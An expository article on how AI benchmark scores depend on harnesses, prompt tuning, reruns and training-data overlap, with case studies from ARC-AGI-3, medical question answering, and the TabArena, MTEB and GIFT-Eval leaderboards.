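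Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site, made the same comparison and later corrected it, because Sol's score came from the Standard condition and Astra's did not. Under the Standard condition Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol in two months. ARC Prize's *Results* page makes it easy to make the same mistake, because it lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column.

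The same gap appears in later models from three companies. Faisal gives the Standard scores and identifies the 100% and 97.5% in this table as Provider Adapter results. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's single column. It must also be a Provider Adapter score, because the model's Standard score was 81.2%.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
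| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |

Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, but neither lead is decisive. The Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. Fable's 11-point lead with the Standard harness comes from a single run on 55 games. The standard error of that lead could be as high as eight points, though it is probably smaller because both models played the same games.

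### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants its main leaderboard to show how well a general model handles a problem nobody prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future general systems won't need outside help designed for each new task. ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human ingenuity that went into the software around it. With one shared interface, no company can gain an advantage by engineering a better harness, and anyone can see what information the harness passed to the model.

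OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test that deletes the reasoning shows how a model performs in a setup that few customers would choose. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also says that any developer can switch on the same features, so a customer can buy the assembled system too.

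ARC Prize's own comparison with people supports OpenAI here. It likens a model taking the official test to a person who walks into its testing centre without instructions, tools or practice. But that person still remembers the previous move and the reason for it. Sol's harness made it more like a player who loses all memory after each move and has to rely on a notebook.

A shared interface may also favor some models over others. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its models to write good notes, removing the retained reasoning hurts the first company's models more. This might explain why Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points and Fable 5.2 loses only 17, although Argon may instead be worse at deciding what to write down. Keeping useful notes is a real skill, but most readers don't think an ARC-AGI-3 score measures it.

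The Provider Adapter also has a weakness, since each company chooses its own settings. Chollet told The Decoder that this creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts it if the settings and costs are clearly reported. In its paper, ARC Prize had already predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up inside companies' products, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

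The Provider Adapter score is more useful for someone choosing a product. The Standard score is better for tracking models over time, if ARC Prize keeps the harness and prompt fixed. ARC Prize now publishes both, which settles most of the dispute as long as people don't compare one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score.

### Harnesses built for the games

Besides memory, other harnesses supply knowledge or methods for the games, which can turn a general model into a specialist without changing its weights. ARC Prize demonstrated this with an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human play.

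A harness can also contain written advice. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public games, and that Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% by learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. Bedi openly presents this as agents learning from one another, and it is a useful result about sharing knowledge. But RHAE is meant to count the actions a player needs when it first encounters a game, and a player with a manual has skipped much of the exploration.

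Schema is less specialized than that, since it supplies a method and leaves the model to discover each game's rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a computer program and tests whether the program correctly predicts the results of moves it has already made. Once it does, the model can use the program to plan moves before making them in the real game.

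This is a sensible way to learn a game, and it suits the scoring unusually well. Moves inside the program don't count as actions, so the system can simulate thousands of them without lowering its score.

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reported both scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them. With ARC Prize's own harness, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games.

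NVIDIA's system, AVO, has a better claim to be general. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors, including in one seven-day run. AVO stores what it has learned outside the model's limited context, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck or repeats itself. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected this agent to the games through a new interface partly based on VISTA, another ARC-AGI-3 harness. The model received each frame as a text grid, with no description of the rules.

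With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games. VISTA finished the same 183 levels with the same model in 7,542 actions, about 14% more than AVO's 6,624. NVIDIA says in its introduction that AVO "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but later in the article warns against treating the difference as a measure of what AVO contributed. The warning is right, because the 30% came from the semi-private games, with a different harness and reasoning setting.

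Better memory could account for much of what these harnesses add. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that keeps the game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. According to the research behind it, Schema and another specialized harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this system for similar scores. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition also gave a model its complete history and let it search that history with code.

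*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests how much each component contributes by adding them one at a time across four agents. The first works with text alone, the second writes the game as a program, the third also simplifies that program on a schedule, and the fourth must also reproduce every recorded observation exactly.

### Do these harnesses work on unfamiliar games?

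ARC Prize argues that success on familiar games mostly doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

This example shows that the harness transferred unevenly, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Neither of those two games was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% is a success on an unfamiliar game.

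The contest provides better evidence because entries play hidden games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. An earlier Tufa entry, which won ARC Prize's milestone prize for the period up to June 30, let a small open model explore each game by writing Python. Its harness kept only recent messages, and the team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. The final entry may differ, but its score shows that a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on games its makers have never seen. For leaderboard purposes, it is still a specialist, since nobody has shown that it is good at anything else.

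### Rerunning the games that went badly

Schema's scores have a second problem, unrelated to the harness. For one score, Zeng and colleagues ran every public game once with Opus 4.8, then used Fable 5 to rerun each game that had scored below 80. For the other, they did the same with Sol, using its extra-high setting for the first run and its max setting for the reruns. They kept the higher of the two results for each rerun game. They disclose this rule and applied it consistently, but it can raise a score but not lower it.

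Suppose a system scores 100 on a game 70% of the time and 40 the rest of the time. Its true average is 82. If its developers rerun every game that scored 40 and keep the better result, a game ends up at 40 only when both runs go badly, which happens 9% of the time. The reported average is

$$0.91 \times 100 + 0.09 \times 40 = 94.6$$

The system has gained almost 13 points without getting any better, because only its unlucky results were replaced. Running every game twice and averaging all the results would still give about 82.

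The ARC puzzles also allow two attempts, but every solver gets two and submits both answers without learning whether the first was right. Here the developers used the official score to decide which games to repeat. RHAE is also supposed to count the actions used for exploration, but the actions in a discarded run aren't counted. If a failed run and a successful run each take as many actions as the human baseline, counting both would give 25% for a game that the rerun rule records as 100%.

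We can roughly estimate how much the reruns helped Schema. If each run of a game scores either 0 or 100 and both runs have the same chance of success, a final score of 98.98% means that Schema failed about 1% of games twice. It would then fail about 10% of games in a single run and score about 90%. For Schema with Sol, which scored 95.35%, the same calculation gives about 78%. These estimates could be too high because the second runs used a different model or more reasoning, or too low because some games are much harder than others and a second run helps less with those. Either way, Schema probably scores well without reruns, though perhaps not close to 99%.

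The 98.98% also combines results from both Claude models. Depending on how many game scores fell below 80, it could come almost entirely from Opus 4.8 or in large part from Fable 5.

### Are the public games easier or harder?

Schema and AVO have published scores only for the public games, so it matters whether those games are easier or harder than the hidden ones. ARC Prize has contradicted itself on this. In its April 2026 paper, it calls the public games "materially easier" and says it made the private set, which includes the semi-private games, significantly harder for both people and AI. Its current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that systems should score higher on the semi-private set.

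The April account is more convincing. It explains that ARC Prize chose easier games for the public set so that they would introduce the format and be fun to play. Sol's results also fit this account. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. This is weak evidence, because with only 25 public and 55 semi-private games, a difference of 5.6 points could easily be chance. But the difference is in the direction that the April paper predicts, and the policy gives no figures for its own claim.

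The policy is the newer document, and ARC Prize has seen far more results than it has published, so it may know of systems that do better on the hidden games. The two claims could also both be true, for different systems. RHAE divides by human performance, so a game that takes people many actions doesn't necessarily produce a low AI score. But for now it is safer to assume that a public score overstates how well a system would do on the semi-private games, especially if its developers could study the public games while building the harness.

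One contest entrant told ARC Prize that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. ARC Prize's verification rule allows a gap of up to 15 points between scores on the public and semi-private games, so Schema would need about 84% on the semi-private games to have its 98.98% accepted.

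## Medical question answering: general models against medical ones

Before the ARC-AGI-3 dispute over harnesses, medicine had a similar dispute over prompts. The best-known test was MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In May 2023, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a language model it had fine-tuned for medicine, scored up to 86.5%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with a simple prompt. That November, a Microsoft team raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with a prompting method called Medprompt and no medical fine-tuning.

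### What each side had to work with

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google built Med-PaLM 2. Google fine-tuned a general model, PaLM 2, on about 193,000 exam questions from the training sets of MedQA and a similar Indian benchmark, plus 64 questions with longer answers. For each test question, the model generated 11 explanations with answers, then received all 11 as input and generated 33 revised answers. The most common revised answer counted as its final answer.

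*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Medprompt, which also starts with the training questions. GPT-4 answers each one and explains its reasoning, and the software keeps only the explanations that lead to the right answer. For each test question, the software adds the five most similar training questions to the prompt, along with GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Shuffling helps because language models tend to favor options in certain positions, such as the first, regardless of their content.

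| | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tuning | About 193,000 exam questions | None added by Microsoft |
| Examples in the prompt | The same few for every question | The five most similar training questions |
| Reasoning in the examples | Written by people | Written by GPT-4 |
| Calls to the model per question | 44 | 5 |
| Final vote | Over 33 revised answers | Over 5 answers, with shuffled options |
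| Choice of method | The best one for each benchmark | One method for all benchmarks |
| MedQA score | 85.4% (86.5% for a version tuned only on MedQA) | 90.2% |

Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's techniques one at a time. The written-out reasoning raised the MedQA score by 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled vote raised it by 2.2 points each. These figures are approximate, because adding the techniques in a different order would have changed the gain measured for each. Using 20 examples and 11 votes added only another 0.4 points. Nothing in the method is specific to medicine, and it helped about as much on exams in other fields, including law and accounting.

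GPT-4 also did better with its own explanations than with the expert-written ones from Google's prompt, scoring 86.9% against 83.8% with five fixed examples and no vote. Giving GPT-4 the same reasoning examples as Med-PaLM 2 would therefore have put it at a disadvantage.

In the simplest condition that both teams reported, with five plain examples in the prompt and no voting over multiple answers, GPT-4 scored 81.4% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%. The gap is about one standard error, so this is a tie. Med-PaLM 2's later lead came mostly from using 44 calls per question, and GPT-4 then overtook it by scoring 90.2% with Medprompt. Nori and colleagues did not test Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt, so that score doesn't show which model would do better if both used it.

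The result also doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is useless, because the two models had different starting points. Both systems used MedQA's training questions, but Google trained its model on them while Microsoft put them in the prompt. There is a similar difference in how HRM and ordinary language models use ARC's demonstrations.

### The same model with and without medical training

A researcher can isolate the effect of medical training by comparing a medical model with its base model, the general model it was built from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for seven medical language models, most of them based on Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3. The models in each pair have the same design and size, and differ only in the extra medical training.

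For each model and benchmark, the team tried up to 110 prompts, combining 11 formats with 10 sets of three examples. They picked the prompt that worked best on separate validation questions and used it for the test. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the work to ten medical models and to questions about real clinical notes. They also compared the two models in a pair after giving both the same further fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions. Each percentage in the table is a share of all pairings of a medical model with a benchmark.

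| Condition | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, three examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| The same, with the model restricted to the option letters | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after the same fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after the same fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

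With prompting alone, the medical models lost to their base models on exam questions about three times as often as they beat them. But many of these losses seem to have come from badly formatted answers. When the software restricted each model's answer to the option letters, the medical models' losses fell by more than half, while their wins hardly changed. The extra training had apparently made some models worse at following instructions but not at medicine.

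Once both models had the same fine-tuning, the medical models were better on exam questions in just over half of the pairings and never significantly worse. But the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points, and medical models built on the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2. On clinical notes, nearly every pairing was a tie.

### When the same prompt is unfair

Researchers often choose a prompt that suits their new model and then run the older model with the same prompt. Jeong and colleagues tested how much this affects results. When they chose a prompt separately for each model, a medical model called Clinical-Camel did not beat its base model, Llama 2, on any of 11 exam benchmarks and lost on four. When they ran both models with the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won on six and lost on none.

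The best prompts for the two models could be almost identical. On one benchmark, Clinical-Camel's prompt put the word "Question" between asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2's put three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The instructions were the same, though the worked examples could differ.

Ignoring statistical uncertainty distorts the results further, because statistical ties are then counted as wins or losses. In tests without worked examples, the medical models beat their base models by a statistically significant margin in 9.4% of pairings. When Jeong and colleagues chose prompts only for the medical models and counted any difference in accuracy, the figure rose to 70.5%. They made both changes together, so the choice of prompts alone doesn't account for the whole increase.

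Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not always fair, because even a prompt that nobody has tuned may happen to suit one model better. It is fairer to try the same number of prompts on each model, using the same questions.

Trying many prompts gives researchers more chances to overfit. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with every prompt. On 500 validation questions, its score has a standard error of about two points, so the highest of 110 independent scores would be about five points too high. The actual inflation would be smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, but it could still be larger than the effect of medical training.

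Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this inflation, so Jeong and colleagues used separate validation and test questions. Nori and colleagues similarly set aside 20% of each benchmark until they had finished designing Medprompt. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the team had probably not overfitted its method to the questions it had worked with. The team acknowledges that this check can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training.

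The prompt search also has to be equally thorough for both models. If a medical model's makers had published a recommended format, Jeong and colleagues kept it and varied only the examples, so they chose from 10 prompts for BioMistral instead of 110. With three examples in the prompt, BioMistral still had the best record of the seven medical models, beating its base model on six of 13 exam benchmarks and losing on none, so the smaller search can't explain the other models' poor results.

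Tuning a prompt for each model requires questions with known answers, which a doctor typing into a chat window doesn't have. The tuned scores are therefore a better guide to what the models can do than to what such a user will get.

### Does medical training still help?

Newer medical models do better against their base models on broad sets of benchmarks. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a win rate of 0.461, and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, had 0.502. For the 4-billion-parameter versions, the figures were 0.321 and 0.378. Warner and colleagues did not tune prompts for each model, but they noticed that medical models often ignored formatting instructions, so they wrote a more lenient grader. This should prevent many of the formatting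 losses that Jeong and colleagues saw.

The results are less consistent on tasks closer to clinical work. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that MedGemma 4B beat its base model in most specialties, but that the 27B version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) used tasks from real clinical records and found that MedGemma 4B and several other medical models did worse than their base models, despite large gains on exam questions. The paper suggests that training data based on exams or synthetic text doesn't reflect the complexity of real records.

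The results also depend on the type of question. In *Med-CMR* (2025), which tests reasoning about medical images, every medically tuned model did worse than its base model on multiple-choice questions. The gap narrowed on open-ended questions, and some medical models did better than their base models. Warner and colleagues found a similar pattern for Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model. It scored about the same as its base model on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516), although language models graded the open-ended answers.

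The gains from medical training can be smaller than the differences between general models. *RSIMed* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on diagnosis and raised its score on a set of professional clinical tasks from 0.291 to 0.303. Two general models, Kimi-K2.6 and Grok-4.3, still scored higher. *Sage-Med* (2026) compared 22 medical models with 29 general ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. The general models averaged 78.14% on text understanding, compared with 65.00% for the medical ones.

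Averages like these can help a buyer, but they are weak evidence of what medical training does, because the general models may be newer, larger or better trained in other ways. Most of the medical models tested in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* did no better than several general ones, but the paper likewise warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

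Specialists have a much clearer lead in predicting what will happen to hospital patients. The usual measure is AUROC. For predicting deaths, it is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a general language model that received only a prompt scored between 0.528 and 0.627 on four such tasks. A language model trained on patient records reached 0.887 for deaths in intensive care. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) also found that every trained model far outperformed the prompted ones. The prompted models had no example patients to learn from, so these results show the value of training on patient records more than any weakness in general models.

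### Medical products against general chatbots

Doctors mostly choose between finished products, and two studies comparing such products reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with clinical tools such as OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers physicians' questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives figures from the version later published in *Nature Medicine*. Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions, and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer saw "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design and conclusions.

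Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence. On accuracy, its win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which may have hurt it, because every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

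The source of the questions could explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence users, while the clinicians' questions in the earlier study came from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask the two services different things. But OpenEvidence also won on accuracy by 14.1% when Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions, so the grading and the model versions probably matter too.

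OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, though they agreed on the plan in advance and analyzed the results independently. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, and the preference for its answers was weaker among those without one.

The general models had web search but little medical prompting, whereas OpenEvidence had designed its product for these users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tuned for each general model might have improved its answers. The comparison is a reasonable guide for a doctor who uses each product without customizing it, but a hospital that can write and test its own prompts might get a different ranking.

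## Leaderboards that label training, tuning and data overlap

In the ARC and medical comparisons, readers mostly have to search papers to learn how much training and tuning went into a score. A few leaderboards put some of this information in the table. TabArena, which covers tabular prediction, lists the same model up to three times with different amounts of tuning. MTEB, for text embeddings, and GIFT-Eval, for time series, mark models trained on the benchmark's own data.

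### Three entries for one model

Tabular prediction means filling in one column of a table from the others, such as whether a bank's customer will leave. The standard tools are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Data scientists train a new set for each dataset. TabPFN and similar pre-trained models instead take the rows with known values as context and usually predict the missing values without changing their weights. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes Google's model of this kind, which was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables.

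TabPFN handles only tables, so it is a specialist compared with Gemini, but among the models on TabArena it is the closest to a generalist because it uses the same weights for every dataset.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) launched its leaderboard with 16 models and 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. A *default* entry uses a model's standard settings. For a *tuned* entry, the software also tries 200 random settings, compares them using only the training data, and keeps the best. A *tuned and ensembled* entry takes a weighted average of the predictions from several settings. Even the default entries for tree-based models involve some averaging, because TabArena trains eight copies of each model on overlapping parts of the training data and combines them.

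The board ranks entries by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset is a match between every pair of entries, and the one with the lower error wins. If one entry's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of the time. The default random forest, an older tree method, has a fixed rating of 1000. The table shows the 2025 ratings of the seven strongest models that had all three entries, and their order in each column.

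| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 (1st) | 1475 (1st) | 1489 (4th) |
| TabM | Neural network, trained per dataset | 1348 (2nd) | 1455 (2nd) | 1552 (2nd) |
| TabPFNv2 | Pre-trained | 1317 (3rd) | 1346 (7th) | 1414 (7th) |
| ModernNCA | Neural network, trained per dataset | 1302 (4th) | 1404 (5th) | 1435 (6th) |
| RealMLP | Neural network, trained per dataset | 1246 (5th) | 1349 (6th) | 1569 (1st) |
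| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 (6th) | 1409 (4th) | 1446 (5th) |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 (7th) | 1450 (3rd) | 1532 (3rd) |

With default settings, CatBoost should beat LightGBM on about 79% of datasets, but after tuning and ensembling, LightGBM should win on about 56%. RealMLP gains 323 points between its first and last entries, while CatBoost gains 57, probably because its default settings were already good. RealMLP's rise from fifth place is real, but its final lead over TabM is too small to matter, given 95% intervals of roughly 25 points either way.

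The gains from tuning and ensembling require much more training time. RealMLP's default entry took a median of 22 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, while its tuned and ensembled entry took 6,565 seconds, about 300 times as long. The first column is therefore more useful to readers who need a quick answer, and the last to those who can leave a machine running overnight.

Erickson and colleagues include developers of RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2, a disclosed conflict of interest. They chose most of the search ranges with each model's developers, which makes poor tuning of rival models less likely. Every tunable model also got 200 tuning attempts.

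### Models that cannot run on every dataset

TabPFNv2's low position in the last two columns partly results from how TabArena treats missing scores. The model could handle at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 categories, which ruled out 18 of the 51 datasets. Erickson and colleagues filled in the default random forest's score for those 18. Tuning TabPFNv2 can't improve these filled-in scores, so the table also understates how much the model gains from tuning.

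The tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 had the lowest error on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, yet it came 11th by Elo, with an average rank of 14.9. That average includes 18 datasets where TabPFNv2's results were missing and a random forest's were used instead. If the random forest placed about 33rd on those 18, as it did overall, TabPFNv2 must have averaged about fifth on the other 33. RealMLP, the top entry by Elo, had an average rank of 8.5 over all 51.

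TabArena's maintainers acknowledge on the board that filling in scores penalizes models that can't handle every dataset, so they also publish a separate ranking for the datasets each of these models can handle. TabPFNv2 led by a large margin on the 33 datasets it can handle. The full ranking suits a company that wants one tool for all its tables, because it counts the datasets where a model fails. A researcher with 2,000 rows can ignore those failures and use the separate ranking.

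Another option is to skip the missing matches. Kalelioğlu, in *Tabular Models Benchmark* (2026), rated Amazon's Mitra model only on the 12 of 19 datasets that were small enough for it. This avoids borrowed scores, but Mitra's rating reflects only its performance on small datasets, and readers can't tell that from the rating alone.

### The current standings

Newer pre-trained models have fewer size limits, and they have overtaken the tuned trees. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the standings of October 2026, with 99 entries. These are some of them:

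| Place | Entry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo-Tabular, default | 1957 |
| 2 | LimiX-2, default | 1948 |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5, default | 1859 |
| 6 | TabFM, default | 1781 |
| 9 | Mitra-v2, default | 1761 |
| 16 | TabICLv2, default | 1561 |
| 21 | RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1476 |
| 25 | LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1411 |
| 35 | CatBoost, default | 1361 |
| 36 | XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1359 |

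Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 are effectively tied. The highest entry without pre-training is RealMLP, in 21st place. Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it beats the best LightGBM entry on about 96% of datasets. The Elo rating of RealMLP's best entry has fallen from 1569 to 1476 since 2025, but these ratings depend on which opponents are in the field, so they aren't comparable across dates.

The choice of entries also affects which system comes first. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from September, places a variant called TabPFN-3.5-Thinking first in all five TabArena rankings it presents. That variant is missing from the top of the October list, where the ordinary TabPFN-3.5 is fourth.

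TabArena leaves out very large tables and tables whose rows are not independent. BeyondArena covers these cases with 142 datasets, including "grouped" ones, in which several rows might belong to one patient and the test set contains only new patients. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) found that pre-trained models did well with up to 100,000 training rows but lost to tuned traditional methods on larger or grouped data. They had the resources to try only 25 random settings per model, compared with TabArena's 200, so more tuning might have widened the traditional methods' lead.

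Kumo-Tabular also leads BeyondArena in Cheng and colleagues' October figures, but its expected share of wins against the best LightGBM entry falls to 83%. An overall rating can't show whether the newest models have caught up on large or grouped data. Kalelioğlu says boosted trees have lost their old advantage on large data, but the largest dataset in that test had 48,800 rows, and none of the trees were tuned.

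Tuning still determines which model ranks higher in some comparisons between current models. On BeyondArena's 44 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, TabFM has a rating of 1234. RealMLP has 1099 with default settings, 1219 after tuning and 1274 after tuning and ensembling. TabFM therefore leads by 135 points in a table of default settings only and trails by 40 in a table of each model's best entry, though the 40-point gap is within the margin of error.

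### What the word "default" leaves out

A default entry uses standard settings, but the standard procedure can include training on the labeled rows of the test dataset. According to Kalelioğlu, TabArena's default entry for Mitra-v2 trains the model per task, updating its weights for 50 steps on each training set. TabICLv2's default entry keeps the model's weights fixed.

Mitra-v2 is 200 points ahead of TabICLv2 on TabArena, but it was 45 points behind in Kalelioğlu's test, which skipped the 50 fine-tuning steps. The datasets differ, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a reader who takes "default" to mean "no training" could easily be wrong about which model is better without fine-tuning.

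TabArena's three labels also don't show whether developers tuned a model to the leaderboard before the test. A model that learned only from synthetic tables can't have memorized a TabArena dataset, but its developers can keep adjusting the program that generates those tables until the TabArena score improves. When Cheng and colleagues changed both the generator and the network of an existing model, its rating rose by 336 points on TabArena's 13 regression datasets and by 127 on BeyondArena's 44. The smaller gain on BeyondArena may simply reflect different data, so it doesn't prove tuning to TabArena.

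### MTEB's zero-shot score

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these models to match questions with documents. MTEB, the main leaderboard for text-embedding models, covers many datasets, and most of the overlap problem comes from the training portions of those datasets. A model trained on one of these portions has seen thousands of questions similar to the test questions, though not the test questions themselves.

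Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe the board's measure of this overlap:

$$z = 1 - \frac{\text{benchmark datasets the model trained on}}{\text{all datasets in the benchmark}}$$

A model trained on two of 40 datasets is 95% zero-shot, which is also the score of e5-mistral-7b-instruct on the English benchmark. The number of overlapping datasets comes from the models' developers, and MTEB encourages them to disclose their training data.

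The board's first version of this label hid every model with a score below 100% but kept those whose training data was unknown. A model therefore disappeared from the ranking if its developer disclosed training it on even one benchmark dataset. The filter also removed much of the top of the table for the older English benchmark, where the highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks. After users complained that the filter penalized developers for being honest, the maintainers replaced it with a graded display that keeps models with scores below 100% visible.

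The graded score is more useful because it gives a rough idea of how much the overlap could matter. If training on a dataset helps only with that dataset, it raises a model's average by

$$(1 - z) \times \text{average gain on the datasets it trained on}$$

If training on a dataset raised a model's score on it by ten points, the average score of a model that is 95% zero-shot would be inflated by half a point, and that of a model that is 50% zero-shot by five points. The original filter treated both models alike, even though the first model's score hardly needs correcting.

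But the score counts a dataset as fully used whether the model trained on a hundred of its examples or all of them, and it doesn't count close imitations of the dataset. A developer could have a language model write a million questions in the style of an MTEB dataset, train on them, and truthfully report a score of 100%. Chung and colleagues call the measure a coarse estimate.

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used the labels to look for signs of memorization. It altered the test texts and measured how far each model's score fell. On English data, scores fell by an average of 0.49 points less when the model had trained on the dataset than when it hadn't. This suggests that the models had not just learned particular wordings. Training on the benchmark could still have given them an advantage, because familiarity with a type of question could help even after the wording changed.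 For 19 of the 209 English model-dataset pairs, MTEB's records didn't show whether the model's training data overlapped with the dataset.

### GIFT-Eval's leakage flag

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts of time series, such as electricity use or web traffic. Its creators at Salesforce found direct evidence that overlap matters when they compared the original version of their forecasting model, Moirai, with a new version they trained on data chosen to exclude the test series. On the datasets that overlapped with the original's training data, the original usually did better, and its advantage grew with the length of the forecast. The two versions had different training collections, so leakage may not account for the whole difference. Still, memorization helps most where forecasting is hardest, so this pattern is what one would expect if the original had memorized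 parts of the test series.

Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL*, the benchmark's documentation, shows that the leaderboard gained a yes-or-no column for test-data leakage in August 2025, after several groups asked for fairer comparisons. Submissions also carry a model type: statistical, deep-learning, agentic, pretrained, fine-tuned or zero-shot. The last of these came three weeks after the leakage column, because a model can avoid the test data and still have practised on the benchmark's training data. The two labels combine like this:

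| What the model trained on | Leakage flag | Zero-shot label allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None of the benchmark's datasets | No | Yes |
| Only the training portions that GIFT-Eval supplies | No | No |
| A benchmark dataset obtained elsewhere | Yes | No |

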